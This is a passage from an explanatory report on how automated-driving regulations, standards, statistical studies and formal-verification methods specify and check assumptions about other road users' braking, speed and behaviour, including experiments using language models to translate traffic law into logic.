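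According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. It does not set a single performance figure for this. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session records attached to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

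The manufacturer therefore proposes what is foreseeable, and an official reviews the proposal. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to make sure it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. An auditor who thinks 6 m/s² is too low for the lead vehicle's braking can object but has to argue the point, and two auditors may disagree.

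Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them. A new workshop on implementation first met on 15 October. More numbers may come from individual countries. China's representative told the UN forum in January that China's national regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

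Britain uses nearly the same human standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself does not list what such a driver would expect other road users to do.

The United States has no federal limits of this kind either. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, has also asked for public comment on the UN text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and is updating its voluntary guidance. The possible chapters include safety cases and behavioural competencies, and the comment period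 runs until 31 July 2027.

For now, American developers work mostly from state traffic codes. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) cite the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state laws, which forbids drivers to follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". They point out that a developer has to turn this phrase into a numerical distance.

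### Measuring against a model driver

The careful driver in Regulation 157 is an example of a reference-driver model. Such a model offers a way to judge a self-driving car without first agreeing on how hard others may brake or how sharply they may swerve. Testers put the model and the car into the same conflict and compare what happens. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, a paper written mainly at Waymo, discuss three:

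- The Careful and Competent Driver Model, from the Japanese car makers' association, has the fixed delays described above.
- The Fuzzy Safety Model represents a driver who anticipates the risk of a collision and brakes in proportion to it. Regulation 157 includes this model too.
- Waymo's NIEON model represents a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict.

A reference driver is useful only if it is realistic, or if its differences from real drivers are deliberate. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe a 2024 test by Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, who compared the two models in Regulation 157 with recordings of American drivers in everyday traffic. Both models differed significantly from the human drivers. The Careful and Competent Driver Model generally responded later, and the Fuzzy Safety Model responded earlier. A car judged against a model that responds late can be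 excused for crashes that ordinary people would have avoided, so the 21 m in the cut-in example may be too lenient on the ego vehicle.

NIEON sets a higher standard than the average driver because it models a driver who is never drunk and never looks at a phone. Waymo's researchers time this driver's response from when another road user's behaviour becomes surprising. If a car is waiting in a side road, the modelled driver expects it to keep waiting, so the response time starts when it pulls out. The choice of what counts as surprising is therefore another implicit specification. If the point of surprise is set later, the modelled driver brakes later and more crashes count as acceptable.

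Models of this kind test how a driver responds to a conflict, but many of the hardest questions are about what the driver should have done earlier. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues begin with the first person killed by a car in the United States, Henry Bliss, who stepped off a New York streetcar in 1899. A parked truck had forced the car to pass unusually close to the streetcar. Even an attentive driver might have been unable to stop once Bliss appeared. But the driver arguably should have slowed down before entering the narrow space, because passengers could be expected to get off. Someone still has to decide what speed was reasonable beforehand, since a response model tests only the braking.

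The paper also distinguishes *empirical* expectations, about what people will do, from *normative* ones, about what they ought to do. A number can express either. Drivers ought to leave enough room to stop, but many don't, so a car that assumed they did would often be wrong about the driver behind it. RSS uses its limits both as predictions about other drivers and as duties those drivers owe, but traffic recordings can provide evidence only for the predictions.

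### Reading limits off recorded traffic

In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to estimate the values that IEEE 2846 leaves open, using almost three hours of weekday drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Because the drone films from above, parked cars do not hide anyone.

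Their program treats each car in turn as the ego vehicle, looks for four scenarios based on the standard, and records how the other road users move. It then uses the most extreme value recorded for each type of road user as the limit.

| Scenario and quantity | Road user | Cases | Limit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the ego vehicle: hardest braking | Vehicles | 328 | 2.0 m/s² |
| | Cyclists | 132 | 2.5 m/s² |
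| | Pedestrians | 3 | 1.0 m/s² |
| Behind the ego vehicle: highest acceleration | Vehicles | 352 | 2.7 m/s² |
| Behind the ego vehicle: weakest braking | Vehicles | 352 | 0.0001 m/s² |
| Beside the ego vehicle: highest sideways speed | Cyclists | 73 | 0.0 m/s |
| Crossing the road: highest acceleration | Pedestrians | 1,464 | 6.5 m/s² |

Certad and colleagues warn that the figures for pedestrians ahead of or behind a car may not be representative, since they come from two or three cases. But some limits based on hundreds of cases are just as unsuitable. The hardest braking by any vehicle ahead was 2.0 m/s², a fifth of the German figure. At 50 km/h, with the response time and ego braking from the worked example, a car that relied on this limit could follow 1.4 m behind the vehicle ahead, even with the corrected RSS formula. If the vehicle ahead might brake at 8 m/s², the car would need 15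 m.

The value for the weakest braking, 0.0001 m/s², has a different problem. A car slowing at that rate from 50 km/h would travel nearly 1,000 km before it stopped. The program apparently recorded the gentlest slowing of any follower, including those with no need to brake, but the standard's value is meant to be the weakest braking by a follower who has to stop. A limit of zero on cyclists' sideways speed would mean that they never drift towards a car, although the same 73 cases include sideways wandering of up to 0.66 m.

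These limits accurately describe three hours of calm traffic on a campus. But a leader's hardest braking matters mainly in an emergency, and the video probably contains few or no emergencies, so the limits can't show what is reasonably foreseeable. The study also has no response times because the dataset does not contain them.

More data would help, but a company would need a lot of it. If nobody in a sample of 328 leaders brakes harder than some limit, the true share who would do so could still be as high as 0.9%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below one in 10,000 would take a sample of about 30,000 leaders, none of whom braked harder than the limit. Collecting that many at the rate of the Aachen recordings would require about 270 hours of video, and the result would apply only to similar roads, hours and weather.

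### What a percentile leaves out

With a large dataset, engineers often set the limit at a percentile instead of the maximum, so that one tracking error cannot determine it. The 99th percentile leaves out one case in 100, and the 99.9th leaves out one in 1,000. How often a driver meets an omitted case depends on what counts as a case. If each time the car ahead brakes is a case, a commuter in city traffic may see hundreds a week, so braking beyond the 99.9th percentile could occur every few weeks. The omitted cases also matter most, because people brake hardest when something has gone wrong.

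Engineers who lack enough rare cases sometimes fit a curve to the common ones and extend it. They usually choose the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which deviations quickly become almost impossible as they get larger. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice on recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. A neural network predicted each vehicle's next acceleration and the typical size of its own error, the standard deviation. The researchers then counted how often the real acceleration differed from the prediction by more than a given number of standard deviations.

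Deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve predicted. A different curve, a shifted power law, fitted much better. If δ is the share of observations more than σ standard deviations from the prediction, then

σ = *a*(δ^*k* − 1)

where *a* sets the scale and *k*, a negative number, determines how slowly extreme behaviour dies away. For one stretch of German motorway, Chen and colleagues found *a* = 2.21 and *k* = −0.223. The table shows how wide a limit would have to be, in standard deviations, to leave out a given share of behaviour there.

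| Share left out | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 15.0 |

Under the bell curve, reducing the chance of exceeding the limit from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 widens the limit by less than a fifth, so a cautious engineer gets a large gain in safety from a small change. Under the power law, the same reduction nearly doubles the limit.

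The factor of 71,000 probably overstates how common extreme driving is. A standard bell curve puts about one observation in 1.7 million beyond five standard deviations. If that was the comparison, roughly 4% of the observations were that far out, too many to be rare extremes. The network probably often underestimated its own error. The study also measured how far driving departed from a prediction, so it does not directly give the chance that the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s². But it is good evidence against extending a bell curve from ordinary driving to emergencies.

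Neither curve can continue indefinitely, because tyre grip sets a firm limit on how hard a car can brake, and it does so where the statistics are weakest. This is a point in favour of the German rule, whose figure of 10 m/s² doesn't require an estimate of how often people brake that hard.

### One in 10,000, many times a day

A rare exception also matters more when more cars rely on the limit. Suppose one lead car in 10,000 brakes harder than a company assumed. A private motorist who drives for an hour a day and follows 20 different cars meets one of these hard-braking cars about once in 500 days. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 10 hours a day in the same traffic, follows 200,000 cars a day and meets 20 hard-braking ones.

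Most of these encounters will not end in a crash. In the worked example, the ego vehicle follows 42 m behind a leader assumed to brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the leader brakes at 9 m/s² and the ego vehicle at only the guaranteed 6 m/s², they collide at about 31 km/h. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops with 14 m to spare.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) say in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* that a self-driving car must have fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours to match the average human driver in Germany. The imaginary fleet drives that many hours in 10 days and meets 200 leaders that exceed the limit. By this benchmark, no more than one of those 200 encounters may end in an accident, even if the fleet has no other accidents. If half of them ended in accidents, the company would need a limit that only one leader in a million exceeds.

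A percentile alone therefore cannot show that a limit is safe enough. Popov and colleagues instead model how often hazards arise, how often the car's perception misses them and how often a missed hazard leads to an accident. Their model connects the assumptions to an accident rate, which people can compare with a target. But the model also needs a lot of data, and one of the transition rates in their example comes from only two observations.

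### What a court would call foreseeable

The IEEE definition covers only whether something can happen and how often. Courts also consider how much harm it would do and how hard it would have been to prevent. In American negligence law, a common test compares the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. A person who omits a precaution when *B* < *PL* may be liable. This test can require a precaution even against a very rare event if the harm would be severe and the burden small.

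Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose that computers should calculate foreseeability with this formula. They object that limits taken from data are rigid, ignore uncertainty and treat an event as unforeseeable merely because it was missing from the simulations. Their own method has four steps:

1. Experts build a library of scenarios that define how a reasonable autonomous vehicle would behave.
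2. The burden is the extra cost of behaving like the reasonable vehicle instead of the real one, including delay and danger to passengers.
3. The probability comes from simulating the possible outcomes from a few seconds before the accident.
4. The loss comes from sources such as insurance data. They use $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 where nobody is hurt.

They apply it to a child who follows a ball into the road. On a quiet residential street, stopping abruptly has a burden of 28,000. Three seconds before the accident, the chances are 60% for a death, 25% for a serious injury and 15% for no accident, so the expected loss is 1,162,965. They call the accident foreseeable because this is far more than the burden. On a busy highway, the car behind could hit the stopping car and kill its passengers, which raises the burden to 1,878,000. The expected loss two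 seconds before the accident is 868,190, which is less than the burden, so they call this accident unforeseeable.

The inputs are illustrative, and whether the accident counts as foreseeable depends on the moment chosen. Four seconds before the accident on the residential street, Kraus and colleagues' table gives a 100% chance of no accident. The expected loss is then 7,100, which is less than the burden, so the accident counts as unforeseeable. They chose three seconds because the car could not predict the accident any earlier or avoid it any later. They acknowledge that where to set this moment is an open problem.

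The method also uses the word "foreseeable" loosely. On the highway, the calculation gives the child a 45% chance of dying, so the danger is foreseeable. The calculation instead shows that stopping abruptly would have been too dangerous. Lawyers normally use the formula to decide whether someone took enough care, and foreseeability is only part of that question. The distinction matters for a self-driving car because a danger it cannot safely avoid at the last moment may be easy to avoid earlier by driving more slowly.

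The criticism of data-based limits applies more to common practice than to IEEE 2846 itself. A child running after a ball is technically possible and has a credible rate of occurrence, whether or not any simulation includes one. The standard's more serious omission is that it ignores severity. It applies the same frequency test to behaviour that would dent a bumper and behaviour that would kill a child.

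### Who should choose?

D'Amato and colleagues think existing law is enough. They want developers to translate it into engineering requirements, and courts to judge the result by the standard of reasonableness that applies to people. A developer knows its cars' brakes and sensors and can set different limits for a bridge in January and a motorway in June. But it earns more if its cars are not slow, and it might not publish its numbers. IEEE describes its standard as "industry consensus guidance", so it too comes largely from the businesses that will use it, although universities and governments took part.

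Limits that companies choose separately can also conflict. The RSS duty not to brake too hard works only if everyone uses the same limit. Suppose one company's car follows at 42 m because it assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but that car's maker allows 10 m/s² and it brakes that hard. If the follower brakes at the promised 6 m/s², it hits the leader at about 42 km/h, even though each car obeyed its own maker's rules.

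A regulator can prevent this by setting one figure for everyone. D'Amato and colleagues give a related reason for self-driving cars to obey traffic codes strictly: lawmakers could then change how the cars drive by changing the code. But public rules are slow to make. Sidley notes that the UN's global technical regulation took roughly 10 years to finalise. A single figure may also be wrong for many roads, and companies may treat it as a reason not to look for a better one.

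Courts can weigh the circumstances of each case, but they act only after someone has been hurt, and they consider one crash at a time. Planning for 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² adds 11 m to the gap, which delays a single car by less than 0.4 s. That delay is negligible compared with a death, so a court would probably favour the longer gap every time. But if every car kept the longer gap, the capacity of a lane would fall by about a fifth. A regulator can take this into account much more easily than a jury can.

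It is probably best to divide the numbers by whom they bind. Limits that road users owe one another, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake, need a common public value. Limits that depend on the place and the weather are better left to companies, provided they disclose the values and an auditor can challenge them. In either case, someone has to check the values against real traffic. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after deployment, and the reports would be much more useful for this if they included how often other road users exceeded an assumed limit, even when nobody crashed.

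## How can expectations be written so that a computer can reason from them?

Suppose a regulator publishes the assumption that "the car ahead will not brake harder than 8 m/s²". A program that checks safety arguments cannot use this sentence yet, because it doesn't specify whether the limit applies at every instant or to the average over a whole stop, or whether it still applies if the car ahead hits something. Each expression in a formal language has exactly one meaning, so whoever translates the sentence into one has to answer such questions.

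### From a sentence to a premise

The shortest translation is an inequality. If *a* is the leader's acceleration in m/s², which is negative when it brakes, the sentence becomes

*a* ≥ −8

This is true or false at a single moment, but the expectation concerns a whole drive. Temporal logic, the logic of what holds over time, supplies the missing part. Its formulas describe a *trace*, a list of what is true at each step of the drive. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, use four operators: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". "The leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s² during the drive" is then

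G(*a* ≥ −8)

Joining this assumption to a guarantee is harder than it looks. An obvious attempt is G(*a* ≥ −8) → G(*gap* > 0), where the arrow means "if … then". But logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. If a car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² in the second hour of a drive, the formula is true of the whole drive, even if the ego vehicle ran into someone in the first hour, when everyone kept to the limit. A better translation requires the gap to stay open until a leader exceeds the limit, or for the whole drive if none does:

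((*gap* > 0) U (*a* < −8)) ∨ G(*gap* > 0)

where ∨ means "or". Both formulas are fair readings of "there will be no collision if the leader keeps to the limit", but only the longer one catches the early crash.

Formulas like these are either true or false of a drive. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses robustness measures, which give a number instead. For G(*a* ≥ −8), the usual measure is the lowest value of *a* + 8 during the drive. This is 1 m/s² if the leader's hardest braking was 7 m/s², and −1 m/s² if it was 9 m/s².

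To prove that cars will not collide, a computer also needs to know how they move. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, use differential dynamic logic, which combines small programs with equations of motion. With 8 m/s² filled in, the expectation becomes two instructions:

*a* := ∗ ; ?(*a* ≥ −8)

The first instruction gives the leader any acceleration whatever. The question mark is a test, and the logic discards every run of the program that fails it. Square brackets around a program mean "after every possible run", so the theorem has the form

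starting conditions → [(choose accelerations; move)∗] no collision

where the raised star means "repeat any number of times". The proof has to cover every leader that passes the test, including one that brakes at exactly 8 m/s² at the worst moment, and no leader that fails it.

### Assumptions the proofs needed

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) rebuilds RSS in the style of a program logic, a set of rules for proving what a program will do from what is true before it runs. Each RSS rule pairs a condition that the car can check now with a proper response. The theorem is that if the condition is true and the car carries out the response, there will be no collision. The proof needs premises about other drivers, which Hasuo takes from the five common-sense rules of RSS. Those rules are also duties for the car itself, but this part of the argument is informal because nobody has defined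 "don't cut in recklessly" mathematically.

In addition to the five rules, Hasuo has to assume that the leader can brake harder than the ego vehicle does in response. Hasuo calls this condition crucial. The original safe-distance formula omitted it, which caused the error that Koopman and colleagues found.

The other addition rules out a comet hitting the car ahead and stopping it instantly, which is physically possible and breaks none of the five rules. Hasuo's reason is that nobody would hold the ego vehicle responsible. That is a reasonable basis for assigning blame, but it does not protect the passengers, and the falling boulder from the earlier example is much more likely than a comet.

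Strauss and Mitsch checked their proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. They left the braking limits as symbols, so one theorem covers 8 m/s², 10 m/s² and any other value. The main step was to find a condition that stays true through every round of choosing and moving. The condition is that the follower, using its weakest permitted braking, would stop at or behind the point where the leader would stop using its hardest. They also proved that the RSS distance is the shortest safe distance, since from any smaller gap some permitted behaviour ends in a crash.

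Their theorem depends on several premises that an engineer might easily leave unstated:

- The leader's hardest braking is harder than the follower's weakest, as in Hasuo's version.
- Neither car rolls backwards. A separate theorem covers cars that drive towards each other, and a car must stop and change gear before it passes from one case to the other.
- The tyres always deliver the chosen acceleration. Including tyre friction would have required much harder mathematics.
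- The computer calculates with exact numbers. Real computers round, and Strauss and Mitsch set the difference aside when they translate the model into the programming language Python.

A car sliding backwards down an icy slope violates two of these at once.

The translation into Python connects the proof to tests. Strauss and Mitsch narrow the general model to one specific way of driving and prove that it stays within the range the theorem covers. The safety proof then carries over to the code. If a model has not yet been proved safe, a crash in its translated code reveals a mistake in the model. In one test, they gave the follower a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun the proper response. A monitor derived from the model raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the crash.

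Rizaldi and Althoff started from the law instead in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. They put motorway rules from the Vienna Convention into Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover, so that a program could decide from a car's recorded data whether the car had obeyed them. The Convention requires enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop, but it gives no figure. To calculate one, they assumed both cars start braking at the same instant and equally hard, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Two cars at equal speeds therefore need no particular gap. A car following one centimetre behind another at 108 km/h would comply, although with a response time of half a second it would travel 15 m before braking.

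Their formula also keeps applying the brakes to whichever car stops first, which in the equations makes that car roll backwards. If the leader is travelling at 20 m/s, the follower at 30 m/s and both brake at 8 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 37.5 m when about 31 m would be enough. This error is on the safe side, but it comes from omitting an assumption that drivers would not think to mention, that stopped cars stay stopped.

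The formulas leave out other parts of the law. The Convention requires drivers to adapt their speed to visibility and road conditions, and to brake only for safety reasons and with their brake lights on. Rizaldi and Althoff found "visibility" and "safety reasons" too hard to define precisely, so their formulas for these rules cover only the posted speed limit and the brake lights.

### "No impacts with pedestrians"

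To use a proof like these, a company has to connect it to the parts of a real car. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with the requirement "There are no impacts with pedestrians". In temporal logic this is G(¬*collision*), where ¬ means "not".

Krook and colleagues begin with a very simple planner that requests the hardest braking whenever the situation is not safe. This alone does not guarantee that the requirement is met, because the planner may overestimate the distance to the person, the brakes may deliver less than requested, or the person may step out faster than the planner allowed for. They note that the assumptions needed to rule out such failures typically emerge during modelling and analysis, when someone tries to complete the proof. Each assumption becomes a formula about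 one part of the system.

In the table, *x*, *v* and *a* are the car's position, speed and actual acceleration, and *r* is the requested acceleration. For the pedestrian, *p* is the true position, *q* is the car's estimate of that position, and *w* is the sideways speed.

| Part | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | ¬*safe* → *r* = hardest braking | If the situation is not safe, brake as hard as possible |
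| Surroundings | *v* ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ *w* ≤ 10 | The car does not reverse, and pedestrians keep to a speed limit |
| Sensors | *q* − *p* ≤ ε within sensor range; if *p* ≥ *x*, then *q* ≥ *x* | The car places nobody more than ε too far away, and never mistakes a person ahead for one behind |
| Brakes and engine | *a* ≤ *r* + δ for any request within the car's limits | The car falls short of the requested braking by at most δ |

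The limits for the sensors and brakes are one-sided, because underestimating the distance to a person or braking harder than requested only adds to that person's safety margin. It may, however, endanger the driver behind.

The study's list of parameters also includes the pedestrian's estimated speed, but none of the four formulas limits the error in it. If the planner uses that estimate to decide what is safe, the proof needs a premise that limits the error. The limit of 10 on the pedestrian's speed has no unit. A limit of 10 m/s would cover nearly everyone, but the study uses km/h for cars, and 10 km/h is only 2.8 m/s. The fastest jaywalker in the IEEE review reached 4.6 m/s. If *w* has a direction, the lower limit of zero also excludes anyone who turns back.

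Krook and colleagues suppose that the proof exists, without carrying it out, and show how a company could use it to divide up a safety target. For example, they allow one impact below 10 km/h in 100,000 hours, and assume that on urban roads at 50 km/h a pedestrian gets in the way once in 1,000 hours. At most one such encounter in 100 may then end in an impact. If the proof is correct, an impact can happen only when one of the formulas is false, so it is enough to keep their chances of being false below 1% in total. Engineers can use recorded drives to test whether the sensors stay within their share of that 1%, and can reuse the recordings when the planner changes.

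Krook and colleagues divide the 1% among the planner, the sensors and the brakes, but leave no share for pedestrians who move faster than the assumed limit. They describe that limit as an assumption without evidence, which someone must validate for the roads where the car will drive. If one pedestrian in 100 exceeded it, this could use up the whole 1%. They allow only one impact above 40 km/h in a billion hours, which on the same roads is one in a million encounters.

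### A correct proof about the wrong world

A theorem prover could not have supplied the missing evidence about pedestrians, because a formal proof establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. Strauss and Mitsch's theorem is still correct when the road is icy, but it does not apply there. A proof does provide a complete list of the conditions that somebody has to check on real roads, which is hard to get in any other way for a system with many interacting parts.

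A prover also cannot check whether a formula means what its author intended. Rizaldi and Althoff explain that a car must keep to the rightmost free lane unless it is an emergency vehicle or is overtaking. Their published formula applies the rule to any car that is "not a priority vehicle or not overtaking". The "or" should be "and". As written, the formula makes an ordinary car break the rule every time it overtakes.

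A similar slip affects the braking limit in Strauss and Mitsch's paper. The printed formula for the leader lacks a minus sign in the case where the gap is too short, so it literally requires the leader to accelerate hard or stand still. This is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text describes the right limit. But a prover would also accept the misprinted premise, and the resulting theorem would cover only leaders that accelerate hard or stand still in that case. Testing a formula on a few ordinary drives is a good way to catch such mistakes, because a rule that forbids all overtaking, for example, would fail on any drive that includes it.

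### Two teams, the same two rules

Traffic law contains few limits as definite as 8 m/s². Motional, a robotaxi company, and Kontrol, which makes software for checking compliance with traffic law, each formalised the same two Nevada rules independently to find out how much a translation depends on the translator. They chose one rule that calls for judgement and one that contains numbers. The first requires a driver to yield to a vehicle that has already entered an intersection from a different highway. The second requires a turn signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and at least 300 feet elsewhere. The teams agreed beforehand on a template with the rule's purpose, the conditions in which it applies and the formula itself.

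Motional and Kontrol used largely overlapping mathematical notation but interpreted the rules differently. Motional tried to capture each rule's purpose, which made its formulas broader and stricter. Kontrol kept to the wording and assumed that other sections of the law covered whatever the text left out. For instance, Motional drew on other sources to add a maximum signalling distance, while Kontrol set none because the rule gives none.

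Someone translating the yielding rule for a computer has to decide who yields when two cars arrive together, or at very different speeds. They also have to decide whether the area to keep clear is the whole intersection or only the part where the two paths cross. The program has to predict the other car's path too, and companies have their own methods for that. The same drive can be legal or illegal depending on these choices.

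The signalling rule causes similar trouble even though it specifies distances. Taken literally, turning "from a direct course" includes following a bend in the road. A car that joins a street 50 feet before its next turn cannot signal for 100 feet on that street before turning. Another Nevada rule forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left, which on one reading conflicts with the requirement to signal for 300 feet.

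Two teams and two rules are too few to show how often translators disagree. The teams thought their readings might not represent the full range, and they mainly reported which words can lead to different formulas. But "reasonable" and "safe" are difficult to translate regardless of the sample. Nevada law requires some drivers to yield until they can proceed with "reasonable safety", but the rule does not define that standard. The developer has to take a definition from elsewhere, such as RSS, and what counts as safe may differ between cars with different brakes.

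Some translators avoid the choice by giving the vague phrase a name without defining it. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 rules of the British Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and if-then rules. Rule 226 requires drivers to use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, and explains that this usually means they can see no farther than 100 metres. In Prolog the condition is a single item, *visibilitySeriouslyReduced*. This keeps the program close to the Code, so that officials can compare the two. But the program omits the 100-metre figure, so the car's perception software must determine whether visibility is seriously reduced.

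### Translation by language model

Translating a whole traffic code into formal logic by hand takes experts a long time, and they must revise the translation whenever the law changes, so researchers have turned to large language models. According to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a 2024 system called TR2MTL used GPT-4 to translate German and Vienna Convention rules into temporal logic and got 72.91% of them right.

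Before translating a rule for use on the road, a system has to determine when the rule applies. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) matched 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to features of a traffic scene, such as a junction or a work zone. A small language model without special training found 96% of the features that applied, but only 19% of those it proposed were correct. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model tended to add junctions and crosswalks, because these usually occur together. Such background knowledge helps with many unstated expectations, but here it led to errors. After the model was trained on a structured list of scene features, 76% of its proposals were correct, and it still found 95% of the features that applied.

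Saha and colleagues tested translation into temporal logic on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words each. They used two language models, each with two settings, as four translators. All four produced formulas with the same meaning 87% of the time on a standard set of short robot instructions, but only 25% of the time on the Virginia code. Motional and Kontrol had a similar experience on a smaller scale.

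Where formulas disagree, the system works out example drives that one allows and another forbids, asks a language model which verdict fits the law, and sends the answers back to the translators for another attempt. It settled on a formula for each of 107 sections. One formula was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human raters judged whether one short drive that broke the formula also broke the law. It did in 89 cases (about 84%).

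Saha and colleagues point out that a correct formula must pass this check, but a wrong one may pass too. Their main example suggests how. Virginia drivers must pull over for an emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit, and stay there until it has passed. The formula expresses "as quickly as" with F, "eventually", which sets no deadline. A robotaxi could block an ambulance, park at the kerb ten minutes later and still satisfy the formula, because by then there is no emergency vehicle left to wait for. The check would probably miss this error, since a car that never pulls over breaks both the formula and the law.

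The system also depends on its vocabulary, a list of 352 basic statements that another language model wrote. Virginia's section on aggressive driving describes several offences, including speeding and following too closely. The list had one entry for all of them, so the system translated the section as "always not driving aggressively".

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1 to turn 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into Prolog. It got 12 right when they gave it example translations to imitate, and 15 when they instead told it to identify who must do what, describe the scene with its unstated facts, and only then write the logic. GPT-4.1 was more than a year old, and newer models may make fewer logical errors, but they will not find a number that the text lacks. Where a rule required a safe distance,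 GPT-4.1 often wrote *safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)* and left "safe" undefined, much as Collenette and colleagues did with visibility.

All the methods failed on three of the rules. One of these, written by a court, says that a pedestrian crossing a road whose lanes are separated by a solid white line "may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left on the oncoming lane". Most of the other rules tell drivers what they must, may or must not do, but this one entitles a person to rely on an expectation about other people. The prompts offered no obvious way to express that, although it is the kind of rule a self-driving car needs most.

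## How can a car or its tester find out that an expectation is false?

A self-driving car can check its expectations as it drives by measuring whether the road users around it stay within the limits that its safety argument assumes. Testers can look for false expectations earlier by having simulated road users break them before a real one does.

### Every place a road user could reach

Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT*, describe software from the Technical University of Munich that calculates the reachable set of each nearby vehicle for the next few seconds. It starts from a list of assumptions about the vehicle:

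- It accelerates, brakes or swerves by at most 8 m/s², about what a good dry road allows.
- It goes no faster than 1.2 times the speed limit.
- Its engine power limits how quickly it can gain speed once it is already moving fast.
- It does not drive backwards.
- It changes only into lanes that run in the same direction.
- It does not cut in so close to the ego vehicle that it breaks the safe distance.

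Under the acceleration limit alone, the vehicle's possible positions form a circle around the point it would reach if it kept its speed and direction. The radius is ½*at*², which is 4 m after one second and 36 m after three. Each of the other assumptions removes part of the circle. The software makes every region slightly too large, so the result still contains every movement the assumptions permit. In one test, a three-second prediction took at most 0.025 seconds per vehicle.

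If the planned path stays out of all these regions, the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call this legal safety in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*.

The regions grow so fast that a long manoeuvre would seldom pass the check. The car therefore checks only the first part of its plan, along with a fallback manoeuvre that leads from there to a safe state, typically a standstill. If both are clear, it drives the first part while it checks the next. If the next part fails the check, the car carries out the fallback it has already checked. Pek and Althoff ran this kind of check in real time on a BMW test car.

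The check can make up for a very poor planner. In a car park in 2018, Koschi and Althoff used a planner that was set to drive a BMW along a fixed path at 2 m/s whether or not anyone was in the way. The car stopped in front of a pedestrian, because no new path passed the check, and set off again after the pedestrian walked away.

### A driver breaks the speed limit

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to turn across a main road with a 50 km/h limit and needs three seconds to get clear. Another car is 57 m from the crossing point. Under the assumptions, the other car drives at most 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), so it can cover no more than 50 m in that time, and the turn passes the check.

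Then the sensors measure the other car at 72 km/h (20 m/s). As with pedestrians, the program raises the broken limit to just above the measured value. In their 2020 version, Koschi and Althoff divide the measured speed by the speed limit and add 0.1, which gives a factor of 1.54, or 77 km/h. (The rule printed in the earlier paper adds the ratio to the old factor instead, which would allow for 132 km/h.) At 77 km/h the other car could cover 64 m in three seconds, so its reachable set now includes the crossing point and the turn no longer passes the check.

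The ego vehicle must use its fallback and stop before the main road. If it is approaching at 8 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 8 m to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act.

The program makes this change only for the speeding car and keeps the assumed maximum of 60 km/h for everyone else. It treats other violations similarly. If a car reverses, the program adds the space behind it to the car's reachable set. If a driver moves into an oncoming lane, the program drops the assumption that this driver respects lane directions. If a vehicle leaves the mapped road entirely, the program removes every restriction on it that depends on lanes.

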